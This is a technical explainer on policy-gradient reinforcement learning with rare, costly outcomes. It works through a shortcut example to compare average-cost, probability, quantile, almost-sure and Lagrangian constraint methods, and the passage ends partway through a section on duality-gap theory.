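# Policy-gradient methods for avoiding rare, high-cost outcomes in reinforcement learning

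## Policy gradients and why rare disasters are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, observes its situation (the state), takes an action, receives a number that measures how well it did (the reward) and arrives in a new state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game, a robot's walk across a room or a chatbot's answer to a prompt. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy. Most policies give each available action a probability and choose at random according to those probabilities. When the policy is a neural network, the probabilities depend on the network's parameters, and training changes the parameters so that episodes get more reward.

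Policy-gradient methods make that change directly. After the agent runs a batch of episodes, the method adjusts the parameters to make actions that turned out well more likely and those that turned out badly less likely. The oldest of these methods is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The best known is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which engineers have used to train simulated robots, video-game players and language models.

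Many tasks also involve a harm, such as a collision, an overdose or a failed power line, that designers would rather keep out of the reward. They can record it as a separate signal, called the cost, and add it up over the episode. This lets them limit the harm as well as discourage it, and a task with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Very large but rare costs are hard to learn from because a policy-gradient method learns from the episodes it samples, and most batches of episodes contain no disaster.

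### How the basic update works

The derivation takes a few lines, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out in much the same form. Let τ stand for a whole episode, p(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces it, and R(τ) for its total score. The expected score of a policy with parameters θ is

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The parameters affect only the probabilities, so the gradient of J, the direction in which it rises fastest, is Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ). Nobody can compute that sum, and it is not yet an average that samples could estimate. The chain rule fixes this. Since ∇log p(τ) = ∇p(τ) / p(τ), it follows that ∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ), and therefore

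∇J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ].

This is an average over episodes that the current policy generates. The probability of an episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the policy's own terms depend on θ. What survives is the REINFORCE formula,

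∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. Each ∇log π term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and the score multiplies it. A positive score pushes the action's probability up and a negative score pushes it down. In practice the program runs some episodes, averages these products, takes a small step, discards the episodes and starts again.

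The environment's probabilities have dropped out of the formula, so the method needs no model of the environment. This also makes rare disasters hard to learn from, because an outcome that occurs one time in a thousand affects the update only through the episodes in which it happened.

Raw scores make the updates noisy. If every episode scores between 100 and 110, every action taken gets a large push upward, and only the small differences between scores show which actions were better. Researchers usually reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one and the average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is therefore zero. The natural baseline is the average score that the policy obtains from that state. Subtracting it gives the advantage,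 which is how much better an action turned out, or is predicted to turn out, than the policy's average in that state.

That average is unknown, so most current methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a scale of how far the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At one end, the estimate is all the reward the agent collected from that moment on, minus the critic's prediction. This is unbiased but varies a great deal from one episode to the next. At the other end, the estimate uses only the next reward and the critic's prediction of the rest. This varies much less, but the critic's errors affect the policy. Generalized advantage estimation, the standard compromise, blends estimates from across the scale, with a single parameter controlling the balance. Where cost is a separate signal, it can have its own critic, as in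 *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), which builds on PPO.

PPO addresses a different weakness. REINFORCE uses each batch for one step, which is wasteful, but taking many steps on the same batch goes wrong because the batch describes a policy that no longer exists. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that this often produces destructively large updates. Their remedy tracks the ratio r between the action's new probability and its old one, and maximises, for each sample with advantage A,

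min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.5. If it turned out well, the objective offers no further gain once its probability has reached 0.6. If it turned out badly, the gain stops at 0.4. Taking the minimum means that the clip only ever removes gains: when the ratio has moved the wrong way, the full penalty stays in force. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39. Clipping makes learning steadier (and changes how much one extreme sample can do), but it adds no information about events that the batch does not contain.

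### The shortcut example

A problem with two actions shows the difficulty. In each episode, the agent chooses once between a safe route and a shortcut. The safe route gives a reward of 1 and has no cost. The shortcut gives a reward of 2, but with probability 0.001 it incurs a cost of 1,000. The shortcut's average cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so a policy that takes it with probability p has an average reward of 1 + p and an average cost of p.

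Whether the shortcut is worth taking depends on how heavily the score weights cost. With a weight of 1, the two routes tie. With a weight of 2, the score is the reward minus twice the cost, so the safe route scores 1, the shortcut averages 2 − 2 = 0, and the best policy never takes the shortcut. But a single trip by the shortcut scores 2 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −1,998 in the other.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and takes the shortcut with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting at p = 0.5. Then ∇log π is 1 − p for the shortcut and −p for the safe route, and the true gradient is p(1 − p) × (0 − 1) = −0.25, which makes the shortcut slightly less likely. In a batch of 100 episodes, 50 of them shortcuts, there is about a 95% chance that no disaster occurs. The estimated gradient is then +0.25, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. If one shortcut does end in disaster,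 that episode contributes about −999 to the total and the batch estimate is −9.75, which has the right sign but is 39 times too large.

REINFORCE is still unbiased here. Its estimates average −0.25 over enough batches, though no single batch gives an estimate close to that. A baseline does not help much, because it subtracts the same amount from the returns of the shortcuts that end well and the one that does not, so the gap of 2,000 between them remains.

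If each shortcut has a probability q = 0.001 of causing a disaster, a run of 100 shortcuts contains no disaster with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. For 1,000 shortcuts the probability is still about 0.37, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. Estimating the average cost takes far more data. After n shortcuts, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is √((1 − q)/(nq)), so reducing it to 10% requires n = 99,900.

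| Shortcuts taken | Expected disasters | Chance of seeing none | Standard error, as a share of the true average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 316% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 32% |
| 99,900 | about 100 | practically zero | 10% |

The formula does not include the size of the disaster, so raising its cost from a thousand to a million would not change the number of samples needed for the same relative accuracy. Either way, the samples must include about 100 disasters. Each sample is one use of the shortcut, so a policy that takes the shortcut in 1% of episodes would need about ten million episodes to collect 99,900 samples.

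*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that in finite Markov chains (systems that move at random between a fixed set of states), a critic that learns from step to step can reach a given relative accuracy with far less data than direct averaging of outcomes. It does so by using the intermediate steps. If a crash usually follows a skid, and skids are fairly common, the critic can learn separately how often driving leads to a skid and how often a skid leads to a crash. The shortcut example has no intermediate steps, so the critic can only estimate the risk there by counting disasters.

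The more worrying case is a learner that has seen no disasters. After 1,000 uneventful shortcuts, its observed costs average exactly zero and have no spread, so an error bar computed from them has zero width. Yet 1,000 trials without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 0.3%, and hence with an average cost of up to 3 if a disaster costs 1,000. Someone has to supply the cost of a disaster, because it appears nowhere in the data.

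Training several critics does not obviously solve this. Hou and colleagues note that rare events leave some cost predictions with little supporting data. Their method trains five cost critics on different random selections of the samples and penalises actions on which the predictions diverge. They add that agreement among the critics does not show that an action is safe. For shortcuts that did not lead to disaster in the samples, all five critics would be fitted to the same target, zero, so their predictions would differ little.

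Meanwhile, every uneventful batch raises p, the probability of the shortcut, which weakens the correction when a disaster finally occurs. A shortcut's score is multiplied by 1 − p, so a single disaster contributes about −999 to the sum at p = 0.5, as above, but only about −20 at p = 0.99. The policy now takes nearly twice as many shortcuts, so disasters happen nearly twice as often, but this doesn't make up for each one's signal being fifty times weaker.

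### Rare actions and rare outcomes

A disaster may be missing from the data for either of two reasons. The policy may seldom take the action that causes it (a rare action), or the action may seldom end badly, however often the agent takes it (a rare outcome). The original shortcut is an example of a rare outcome.

A small change turns this problem into the other kind. If the shortcut costs 1,000 every time but the policy takes it only once in 1,000 episodes, disasters are exactly as frequent as they would be for an agent that always took the original shortcut, and the average cost is the same, 1 per episode. Yet the altered problem is much easier to learn, because one visit to the shortcut reveals its full cost and the agent can gather more evidence by taking it more often. An agent can take the original shortcut hundreds of times without seeing a disaster.

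The distinction matters because several methods measure rarity by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current policy gave to the action it took. Osband (2026) states in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that surprisal is the same whether the reward that follows is good or bad. The altered shortcut, with probability 0.001, has a surprisal of 6.9 (in natural logarithms). For a policy that takes the original shortcut 90% of the time, surprisal is about 0.1 on the disastrous trip and on each of the 999 uneventful ones. Surprisal can therefore single out the altered shortcut but can't distinguish the one bad trip from the rest of the thousand.

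The obvious remedy for rare actions is to take them more often while gathering data. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) tested this for estimating how well a fixed policy performs, varying how often that policy took one high-reward action. Gathering data with a second policy that favoured the action reduced the variance of the estimate most when the original policy seldom took it, and hardly helped when the original policy nearly always took it. The same arithmetic applies when the action's reward is large and negative.

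Learning can also make rare actions rarer. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions, where a bid just below the winning threshold earns nothing. Some policies improved at first, then shifted to bids that almost always lost. They then sampled winning bids so seldom that the data provided little signal for recovery. Near one collapse, the critic's errors were large enough to rank the losing side of the threshold above the winning side. Smaller or adaptive steps and a learned baseline helped REINFORCE, but some runs with a critic still collapsed.

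A disaster can lead to a similar problem. An agent that has one in its first 50 shortcuts will estimate the average cost at 20, when the true average is 1. If cost were given a weight of 0.5, the shortcut would be the better route (2 − 0.5 = 1.5, against 1), but the agent may by then have stopped taking it and have no new samples to correct the estimate. Too few disasters in the data can therefore make an agent either too cautious or too confident, depending largely on when the first disaster occurs in training.

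Exploring more helps little when outcomes are rare. At p = 0.5, an agent that switched to taking the shortcut every time would only double its number of disasters. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a link failing in a computer network or a gust of wind rolling a robot over. In their model, each state has a small probability that the environment alone determines what happens next. They used the term "rare event" only for unusual events that noticeably change the value of a policy. The shortcut differs slightly from their model because the agent chooses whether to expose itself to the risk, but after that choice, whether a disaster occurs is also a matter of chance.

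*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) identifies the same problem in policy-gradient methods. Certain winds can crash a helicopter, and avoiding crashes is central to flying well, but an ordinary policy-gradient method encounters those winds too rarely to learn how to handle them. Both papers change the environment rather than the agent. A simulator produces the event more often than it would naturally occur, and importance sampling reweights the results to keep the averages correct. This requires much more than exploration does, because it needs a simulator that includes the dangerous event and some control over how often the event happens.

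Another option is to search for policies without using gradients. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) trained an agent to find a cooperative partner when most candidates would never cooperate. As willing partners became rarer, gradient information did too, and policy-gradient search struggled. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps the better ones, was unaffected by the rarity. However, the rare event in their study was a single positive reward per episode rather than a disaster. An evolution strategy still compares policies using the episodes it has run, so if none of them contains a disaster, the policy that takes the shortcut will look better.

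Real problems often combine the two kinds of rarity. If an agent takes the original shortcut once in 100 episodes, and the shortcut leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, the agent meets a disaster once in 100,000 episodes. More exploration could raise that rate only to once in 1,000 episodes, even if the agent took the shortcut every time.

A method can change four parts of the REINFORCE formula. It can change the objective, by limiting the cost, penalizing it, or giving the worst episodes more weight than an average would. It can change the samples, so that disasters appear more often than they naturally would. It can change the update direction, for instance by computing separate gradients for reward and cost and choosing a step based on both. It can also change how much each sample counts in the update. Only changing the samples can put a disaster into a batch that would otherwise have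 had none.

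## Limits on average cost, on probability and on the worst case

One way to deal with harm is to leave the reward as it is and rule out every policy that causes too much cost, which requires a definition of "too much". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common definitions. Some limit the average cost over many episodes, and others set limits that must hold in every episode or at every step. In the shortcut example, the choice of definition can determine whether the agent takes the shortcut always, sometimes or never.

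### The average-cost limit

The usual choice is to limit the average. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the definition that most researchers now use. A CMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary decision problem, plus a cost for each action in each state and a limit d. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

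maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The problem can include several costs, each with its own limit. Most versions give less weight to later rewards and costs. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and the problem has no solution if no policy is feasible.

Without a cost limit, a problem with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but with a limit the best policy may have to choose at random. In the shortcut example, a policy that takes the shortcut with probability p has an average cost of p. With a limit of d = 0.5, the best feasible policy therefore takes the shortcut half the time, for an average reward of 1.5. Always taking the safe route would give a reward of only 1, and always taking the shortcut would break the limit.

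Kushwaha and colleagues describe a formulation that explains this. Let x(s, a) be how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Expected reward and expected cost are both sums of these frequencies multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear program, and there is always an optimum at a corner of the feasible region. The shortcut example has two frequencies that add up to 1. Without a limit, the corners are always taking the shortcut and never taking it. The limit removes the first corner and adds one where the policy takes the shortcut half the time. Kushwaha and colleagues link random policies to problems with multiple constraints, but in this example a single constraint is enough to make the best policy random.

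In 2,000 episodes, the half-and-half agent earns a reward of about 3,000, compared with 2,000 for an agent on the safe route, but it also has about one disaster, with a cost of 1,000. That single cost is 2,000 times the limit on average cost, yet the policy meets the limit and is the correct solution to the problem as stated.

The limit would lead to the same policy if the shortcut cost exactly 1 on every trip and never caused a disaster, because the average cost would be the same. Hou and colleagues give the general case, in which a policy with no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest is feasible whenever 0.05L ≤ d. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can also break a safety rule in every episode and still be feasible, provided that the violations are small.

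*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how far single episodes can stray from the average. At each step, an agent either goes left, which adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If average damage may be at most 5, the best policy that ignores past steps goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and 10 in about 13%.

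The REINFORCE formula gives a policy gradient for the average cost when the episode's cost replaces its score. Most algorithms combine this gradient with the reward gradient using a weight on cost that they adjust during training, as the next section describes. To adjust the weight, they must compare the measured cost with d, and this comparison is misleading when disasters are rare. At p = 0.5, the true average cost is 0.5, but the measured average in a batch of 1,000 episodes is 0 with probability 0.61 and at least 1 otherwise.

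### Limiting the probability of harm

Chen and colleagues argue that averages are often unsuitable where safety is critical, since a self-driving car should not have even one collision. They require the agent to stay inside a safe set of states for the whole episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let G be 1 if every state in the episode was safe and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe episode is then the average of G, and its gradient is

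∇P(safe) = E[ G Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This is REINFORCE with G as the score. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on the policy, the same formula holds for any bounded function of the whole episode, with or without a baseline.

As written, only completely safe episodes contribute to the update, because G = 0 for the rest. Everything the agent did in a safe episode becomes more likely, and a dangerous action becomes less likely only because it appears slightly less often in safe episodes. This makes the gradient estimate very noisy. In the shortcut example at p = 0.5, the true gradient is −0.00025, while each safe episode contributes either +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the route. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient would take about four million episodes. With a baseline of 1, safe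 episodes contribute nothing, each disaster makes the shortcut less likely, and about 2,000 episodes give the same precision. The baseline helps much more here than it did with the raw score because G is nearly always 1. However, a batch without disasters now produces no update.

Chen and colleagues also derive a version with a critic that estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe for the rest of the episode. An episode in which the agent leaves the safe set can then still contribute updates for the steps before it left, though the shortcut example has no such steps.

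The probability of disaster in that example is 0.001p. A limit of δ = 0.001 therefore lets the agent take the shortcut every time, and δ = 0.0005 again gives the half-and-half policy. All the disasters are the same size, so the two kinds of limit differ only in their units. If a disaster cost a million, an average-cost limit of 0.5 would restrict the shortcut to one episode in 2,000, but the probability limit would allow it as often as before. A probability limit also does not depend on what happens after the first violation. Once a robot has knocked one item off a shelf, G is already 0, and the limit gives the robot no reason to avoid knocking off the others.

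In longer episodes, researchers often limit the average number of unsafe steps instead, which turns the problem back into an ordinary CMDP. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than this average, so keeping the average below δ is always enough, but it can be far stricter than necessary. Suppose that δ is 0.01 and a policy leaves the safe set in one episode out of 200, staying outside for 100 steps. Its probability of leaving is 0.005, half the limit, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, 50 times what the substitute allows. Chen and colleagues express the substitute as a limit on the share of steps that are unsafe. They show that the reward lost by using it is at most about δ times the rate at which the optimal reward rises as the permitted share increases.

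A looser substitute permits too many unsafe steps. If 1% of steps may be unsafe, a policy can spend 10 steps outside the safe set in every 1,000-step episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) tightens the averaged limit enough to preserve the original safety probability up to a chosen time horizon.

When Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, the direct probability limit tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal was so sparse. They replaced it with a cost for each step, chosen so that a limit on the total implies the probability limit, apart from a small error due to discounting. They also made this cost rise smoothly as the robot approached the edge of the safe set, so that training could respond before a violation occurred. With this cost, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations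 than under plain PPO and eventually earned comparable rewards. Smoothing requires some measure of how close the danger is, such as the height of the robot's body above the ground. There is no such measure for the shortcut, because a trip that will end in disaster looks the same as any other until the disaster happens.

Their theory bounds the constraint violation throughout training if each update uses enough episodes. For the shortcut, limiting the sampling error in the disaster probability to 0.0005 with 95% confidence would take about 35 million episodes per update. This figure is pessimistic because the formula covers any bounded constraint and doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments used fewer episodes than the theory requires.

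### Limiting a quantile

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on average cost can favour the wrong choice. In their example, a car can take either of two roads to its destination, and the road with the lower average cost is also more likely to have very high costs. They limit a quantile of the cost instead. The quantile at level u, known in finance as the value at risk (VaR), is the smallest number x such that an episode costs at most x with probability at least u. Requiring the 99% quantile to be at most d is the same as requiring that no more than 1% of episodes cost more than d.

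A quantile is not an average, so REINFORCE does not apply to it directly. Jung and colleagues approximate it by the average of a modified total cost. To each step's cost c they add

(μ − 1)(c + γq′),

where q′ is the quantile of the remaining cost from the next state and γ is the discount factor. The weight μ measures how strongly the step is associated with episodes whose total cost falls right at the quantile. If the association is stronger than average, μ is above 1 and the step counts as more costly than it was. They calculate the extra term for the old policy and hold it fixed during the update, so that PPO can treat the result as an ordinary cost. The calculation needs the shape of the upper end of the cost distribution, for which they fit a curve to estimated quantiles (a later section covers such estimates).

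The experiments used three simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a series of goals without touching obstacles. Each step in contact with an obstacle cost 1, and the limit for an episode was 15. PPO with an average-cost limit kept the average near 15, but about 35% of episodes exceeded it. The quantile method kept the share of such episodes close to its targets of 10% and 20%. Another method, which approximated the costs by a normal distribution, met the targets only in the simplest task. Even at these targets, episodes that exceed the limit are far from rare.

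A 99% quantile limit allows the shortcut even with d = 0. If the agent always takes it, 99.9% of episodes have zero cost, so the 99% quantile is 0. The agent earns 2 per episode and has a disaster once in 1,000 episodes. The quantile would still be 0 if disasters were ten times as frequent or had a cost of a million each.

Raising the level to 99.95% does restrict the agent. The quantile is then 0 for p up to 0.5 and 1,000 above that, so the best policy again takes the shortcut half the time. But no gradient method could find this policy by following the quantile, which is constant on both sides of p = 0.5 and jumps there. Jung and colleagues assume a cost distribution without such jumps, and their gradient also requires that the same action in the same state always lead to the same next state. The shortcut violates both assumptions. The probability of exceeding the limit, 0.001p, changes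 smoothly with the policy, so it is the better quantity to use here. Neither quantity depends on how bad the worst episodes are, which is the reason for using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of those episodes, discussed in the section on risk measures.

### A limit that holds in every episode

The strictest limit requires the total cost to stay within d with probability one ("almost surely"). *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be good enough.

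To use such an allowance well, an agent has to track how much of it is left. In Castellano and colleagues' left-or-right problem, an agent that may take at most 5 units of damage in any episode should go left five times and then right. An agent that observes only its position cannot count its moves, so its only safe policy is to go right immediately.

Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls with each cost the agent incurs. If it drops below zero, a penalty of size n replaces the normal reward. Because the limit is now part of the environment, any ordinary policy-gradient method can train on the altered problem. With an infinite penalty, the best policy for the altered problem is also the best one that stays within the limit almost surely. With a finite penalty, the value of the altered problem gets closer to the infinite-penalty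 value as n grows.

With this change, PPO and two other standard algorithms never broke the limit in test episodes of a pendulum swing-up task, while methods with average-cost limits broke it in some. In more complex robot navigation tasks, a few episodes exceeded the limit even with the change. Including the budget in the state mattered most in a double-pendulum task, where removing it made the agent so cautious that it left much of the allowed cost unused and did worse at the task.

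These tests provide little evidence about disasters as rare as those on the shortcut. Sootla and colleagues ran 100 test episodes for each of five trained policies. Even 500 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%, six times the disaster rate of an agent that always takes the shortcut.

Any almost-sure limit below 1,000 rules out the shortcut, but whether training learns to avoid it depends on the penalty. If a disastrous trip scores −n instead of 2, the shortcut's average score is 1.998 − 0.001n, which is below the safe route's score of 1 only if n is more than 998. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 for the double pendulum. In the shortcut example, the best policy under that penalty would take the shortcut every time. In their task, however, the agent could incur the penalty at many steps of one episode, so the total could exceed 200. Raising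 n to 10,000 or more led to more violations in their tests, which they attributed to numerical problems. Choosing a large enough penalty therefore requires some idea of how rare the disaster is, and the training signal still comes from a few episodes with huge negative scores.

An almost-sure limit can take less data to learn, because the learner needs to know only whether a disaster can happen, and one occurrence settles that. Castellano and colleagues use this to calculate, for each action in each state, the smallest budget that guarantees safety. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, the number of samples needed for each action grows in proportion to 1/μ. Their formula gives about 5,800 samples for the shortcut at 95% confidence, compared with 99,900 for estimating its average cost to within 10%. However, the method requires knowing μ in advance. If the true disaster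 rate were one in a million, 5,800 trials would almost certainly make the shortcut look safe. The method also needs a simulator or some other way to try any action in any state.

### How strict should the limit be?

Almost-sure limits can make useful behaviour impossible. They would forbid the shortcut even if its chance of disaster were one in a billion. If the safe route also had a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster, an agent that had to choose one of the two could not satisfy the limit. Every car trip carries some risk of a fatal crash, so a self-driving car that had to rule one out completely could not make any trip. Sootla and colleagues accept that their requirement is too restrictive for some applications. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually reduce reward, and they recommend choosing the type of limit according to the level of safety the problem demands.

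Absolute limits make most sense where the agent controls the harmful quantity directly. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors can suffer permanent damage if they exceed their maximum torque even once. The controller chooses the torque, so it can obey the limit and still do the task. The robot arm resembles the altered shortcut from the previous section, which has a cost of 1,000 every time. When a disaster depends on chance, the designer must either accept some risk or give up the activity.

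The best policy for the shortcut example varies widely with the limit:

| Limit | Best policy | Average reward | Disasters | Best policy if a disaster cost 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.5 | Shortcut half the time | 1.5 | 1 in 2,000 episodes | Shortcut once in 2,000 episodes |
| Disaster probability at most 0.001 | Always the shortcut | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | Unchanged |
| Disaster probability at most 0.0005 | Shortcut half the time | 1.5 | 1 in 2,000 | Unchanged |
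| 99% quantile at most 0.5 | Always the shortcut | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | Unchanged |
| Cost at most 0.5 in every episode | Never the shortcut | 1 | None | Unchanged |

Nothing in the example makes one of these rows correct. The algorithm takes the limit as given, and the limit reflects someone's judgement about how much harm is acceptable. However often the agent takes the shortcut, it gains about 1,000 units of extra reward per disaster. Someone who thinks a disaster is worse than losing 1,000 units should never want the agent to take the shortcut, and someone who thinks it is less bad should always want it to. The half-and-half policy is best only because the limit is 0.5, and that figure has to come from outside the problem, for instance from a regulator or an insurer.

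The right figure also depends on how often the system is used. One disaster in 2,000 episodes means about one a year for a machine that runs 2,000 episodes a year, but about 10,000 a year for a service that runs 20 million.

Designers can put off the decision to some extent. Sootla and colleagues trained a single policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and could then set the budget at the start of each test episode without retraining. Designers can also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward instead of setting a limit, but choosing the penalty still involves a judgement about harm, and a less transparent one. When Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid to squat, plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and successful as their constrained method. However, the right penalty varied greatly from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.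 A limit such as one fall in 1,000 episodes is easier to debate, because people can decide whether it is acceptable without knowing how the reward is scaled.

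## Lagrangian methods and the adjustable price on cost

Once a designer has set a limit on average cost, the algorithm has to find the policy with the highest reward that meets it. The policy-gradient update raises a single score, so most algorithms subtract the cost, multiplied by a price, from the reward. The designer can fix that price before training, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust it during training, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

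### A fixed penalty

A fixed penalty has worked better than its simplicity suggests. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained agents on six simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze without touching the walls and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. Any violation ended the episode. They compared five earlier safety methods with their own, which switches to a second, cautious policy when a learned critic predicts danger. One of the five subtracts a constant from the reward at each violation. Unlike the other four, it used neither the risk critic nor the recorded violations used to train that critic, but they included it for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity". Their own method achieved more successes per violation, and the penalty needed heavy tuning for each task.

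In the shortcut example, the two routes tie when the price λ is 1 per unit of cost, or 1,000 per disaster. At any lower price the best policy always takes the shortcut, and at any higher price it never does. The best policy under a limit of d = 0.5 takes each route half the time, but no fixed price makes that policy better than all others. In a task with many routes of graded risk, the average cost would fall in smaller steps as the price rose, so a designer could tune the price to bring the average cost close to the limit.

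### From a limit to a price

The adjustable price comes from a standard construction in optimisation. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price per unit of cost. Take any policy and look for the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy's average cost is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and the smallest value of L is the reward J(π), at λ = 0. If the cost is over the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. The policy whose smallest L is largest is therefore the best feasible policy.

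The dual problem reverses the order. For each λ, we find the policy that maximises L, then we choose the λ that makes this maximum smallest. This is easier because, with λ fixed, the term λd is constant, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The answer to the dual problem is never below the best feasible reward, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

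With d = 0.5, the Lagrangian of the shortcut example is 1 + p − λ(p − 0.5). Its maximum is 2 − 0.5λ, at p = 1, when λ is below 1, and 1 + 0.5λ, at p = 0, when λ is above 1. The smallest of these maxima is 1.5, at λ = 1, where the two routes are equally good. The best feasible policy also earns 1.5, so there is no duality gap. For any limit d between 0 and 1, the best attainable reward is 1 + d, so the optimal multiplier of 1 is the reward gained per extra unit of permitted cost.

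Practical algorithms do not solve a whole learning problem for every λ. They alternate small steps:

θ ← θ + η_θ (∇J − λ ∇J_c)

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)).

The policy step is REINFORCE with R − λC as the score, where C is the episode's total cost. The λ step is gradient descent on L, so λ rises by η for every unit of cost above the limit. The same kind of update can be used in training agents to withstand corrupted observations, where methods usually add a robustness term with a fixed weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) points out that this weight is a Lagrange multiplier held constant, and lets the algorithm adjust it instead.

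### PPO-Lagrangian

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, was an early deep-learning version. According to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, it folds the priced cost into the reward and trains a single critic on the result. Each time λ changes, that critic's predictions go out of date. The usual form of PPO-Lagrangian, now the standard baseline, avoids this by keeping the two signals apart:

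1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, and the program records rewards and costs separately.
2. A reward critic and a cost critic turn these records into two advantages for each action, A for reward and A_c for cost.
3. The program takes several gradient steps on the clipped PPO objective for reward, minus λ times a matching term for cost, the average of max(r A_c, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_c). The maximum replaces PPO's minimum because cost should go down, so the clip again removes only gains.
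4. The program compares the batch's average cost with d and updates λ.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives typical settings. Training lasts ten million steps and updates λ every 20,000 steps, for a total of only 500 updates. λ starts at 0.001 and has a step size of 0.035.

A large λ can make the policy step too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which leaves its best policy unchanged. They also cite an earlier comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate algorithm covered in a later section. Safe RLHF, described in the section on language models, uses the same kind of adjustable price.

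### What the theory guarantees

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero, as in the shortcut example, whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Their proof uses the visiting frequencies from the previous section. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy that produces it, and that policy's reward and cost are the same weighted average of the original two policies' rewards and costs. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which makes the gap zero under these conditions.

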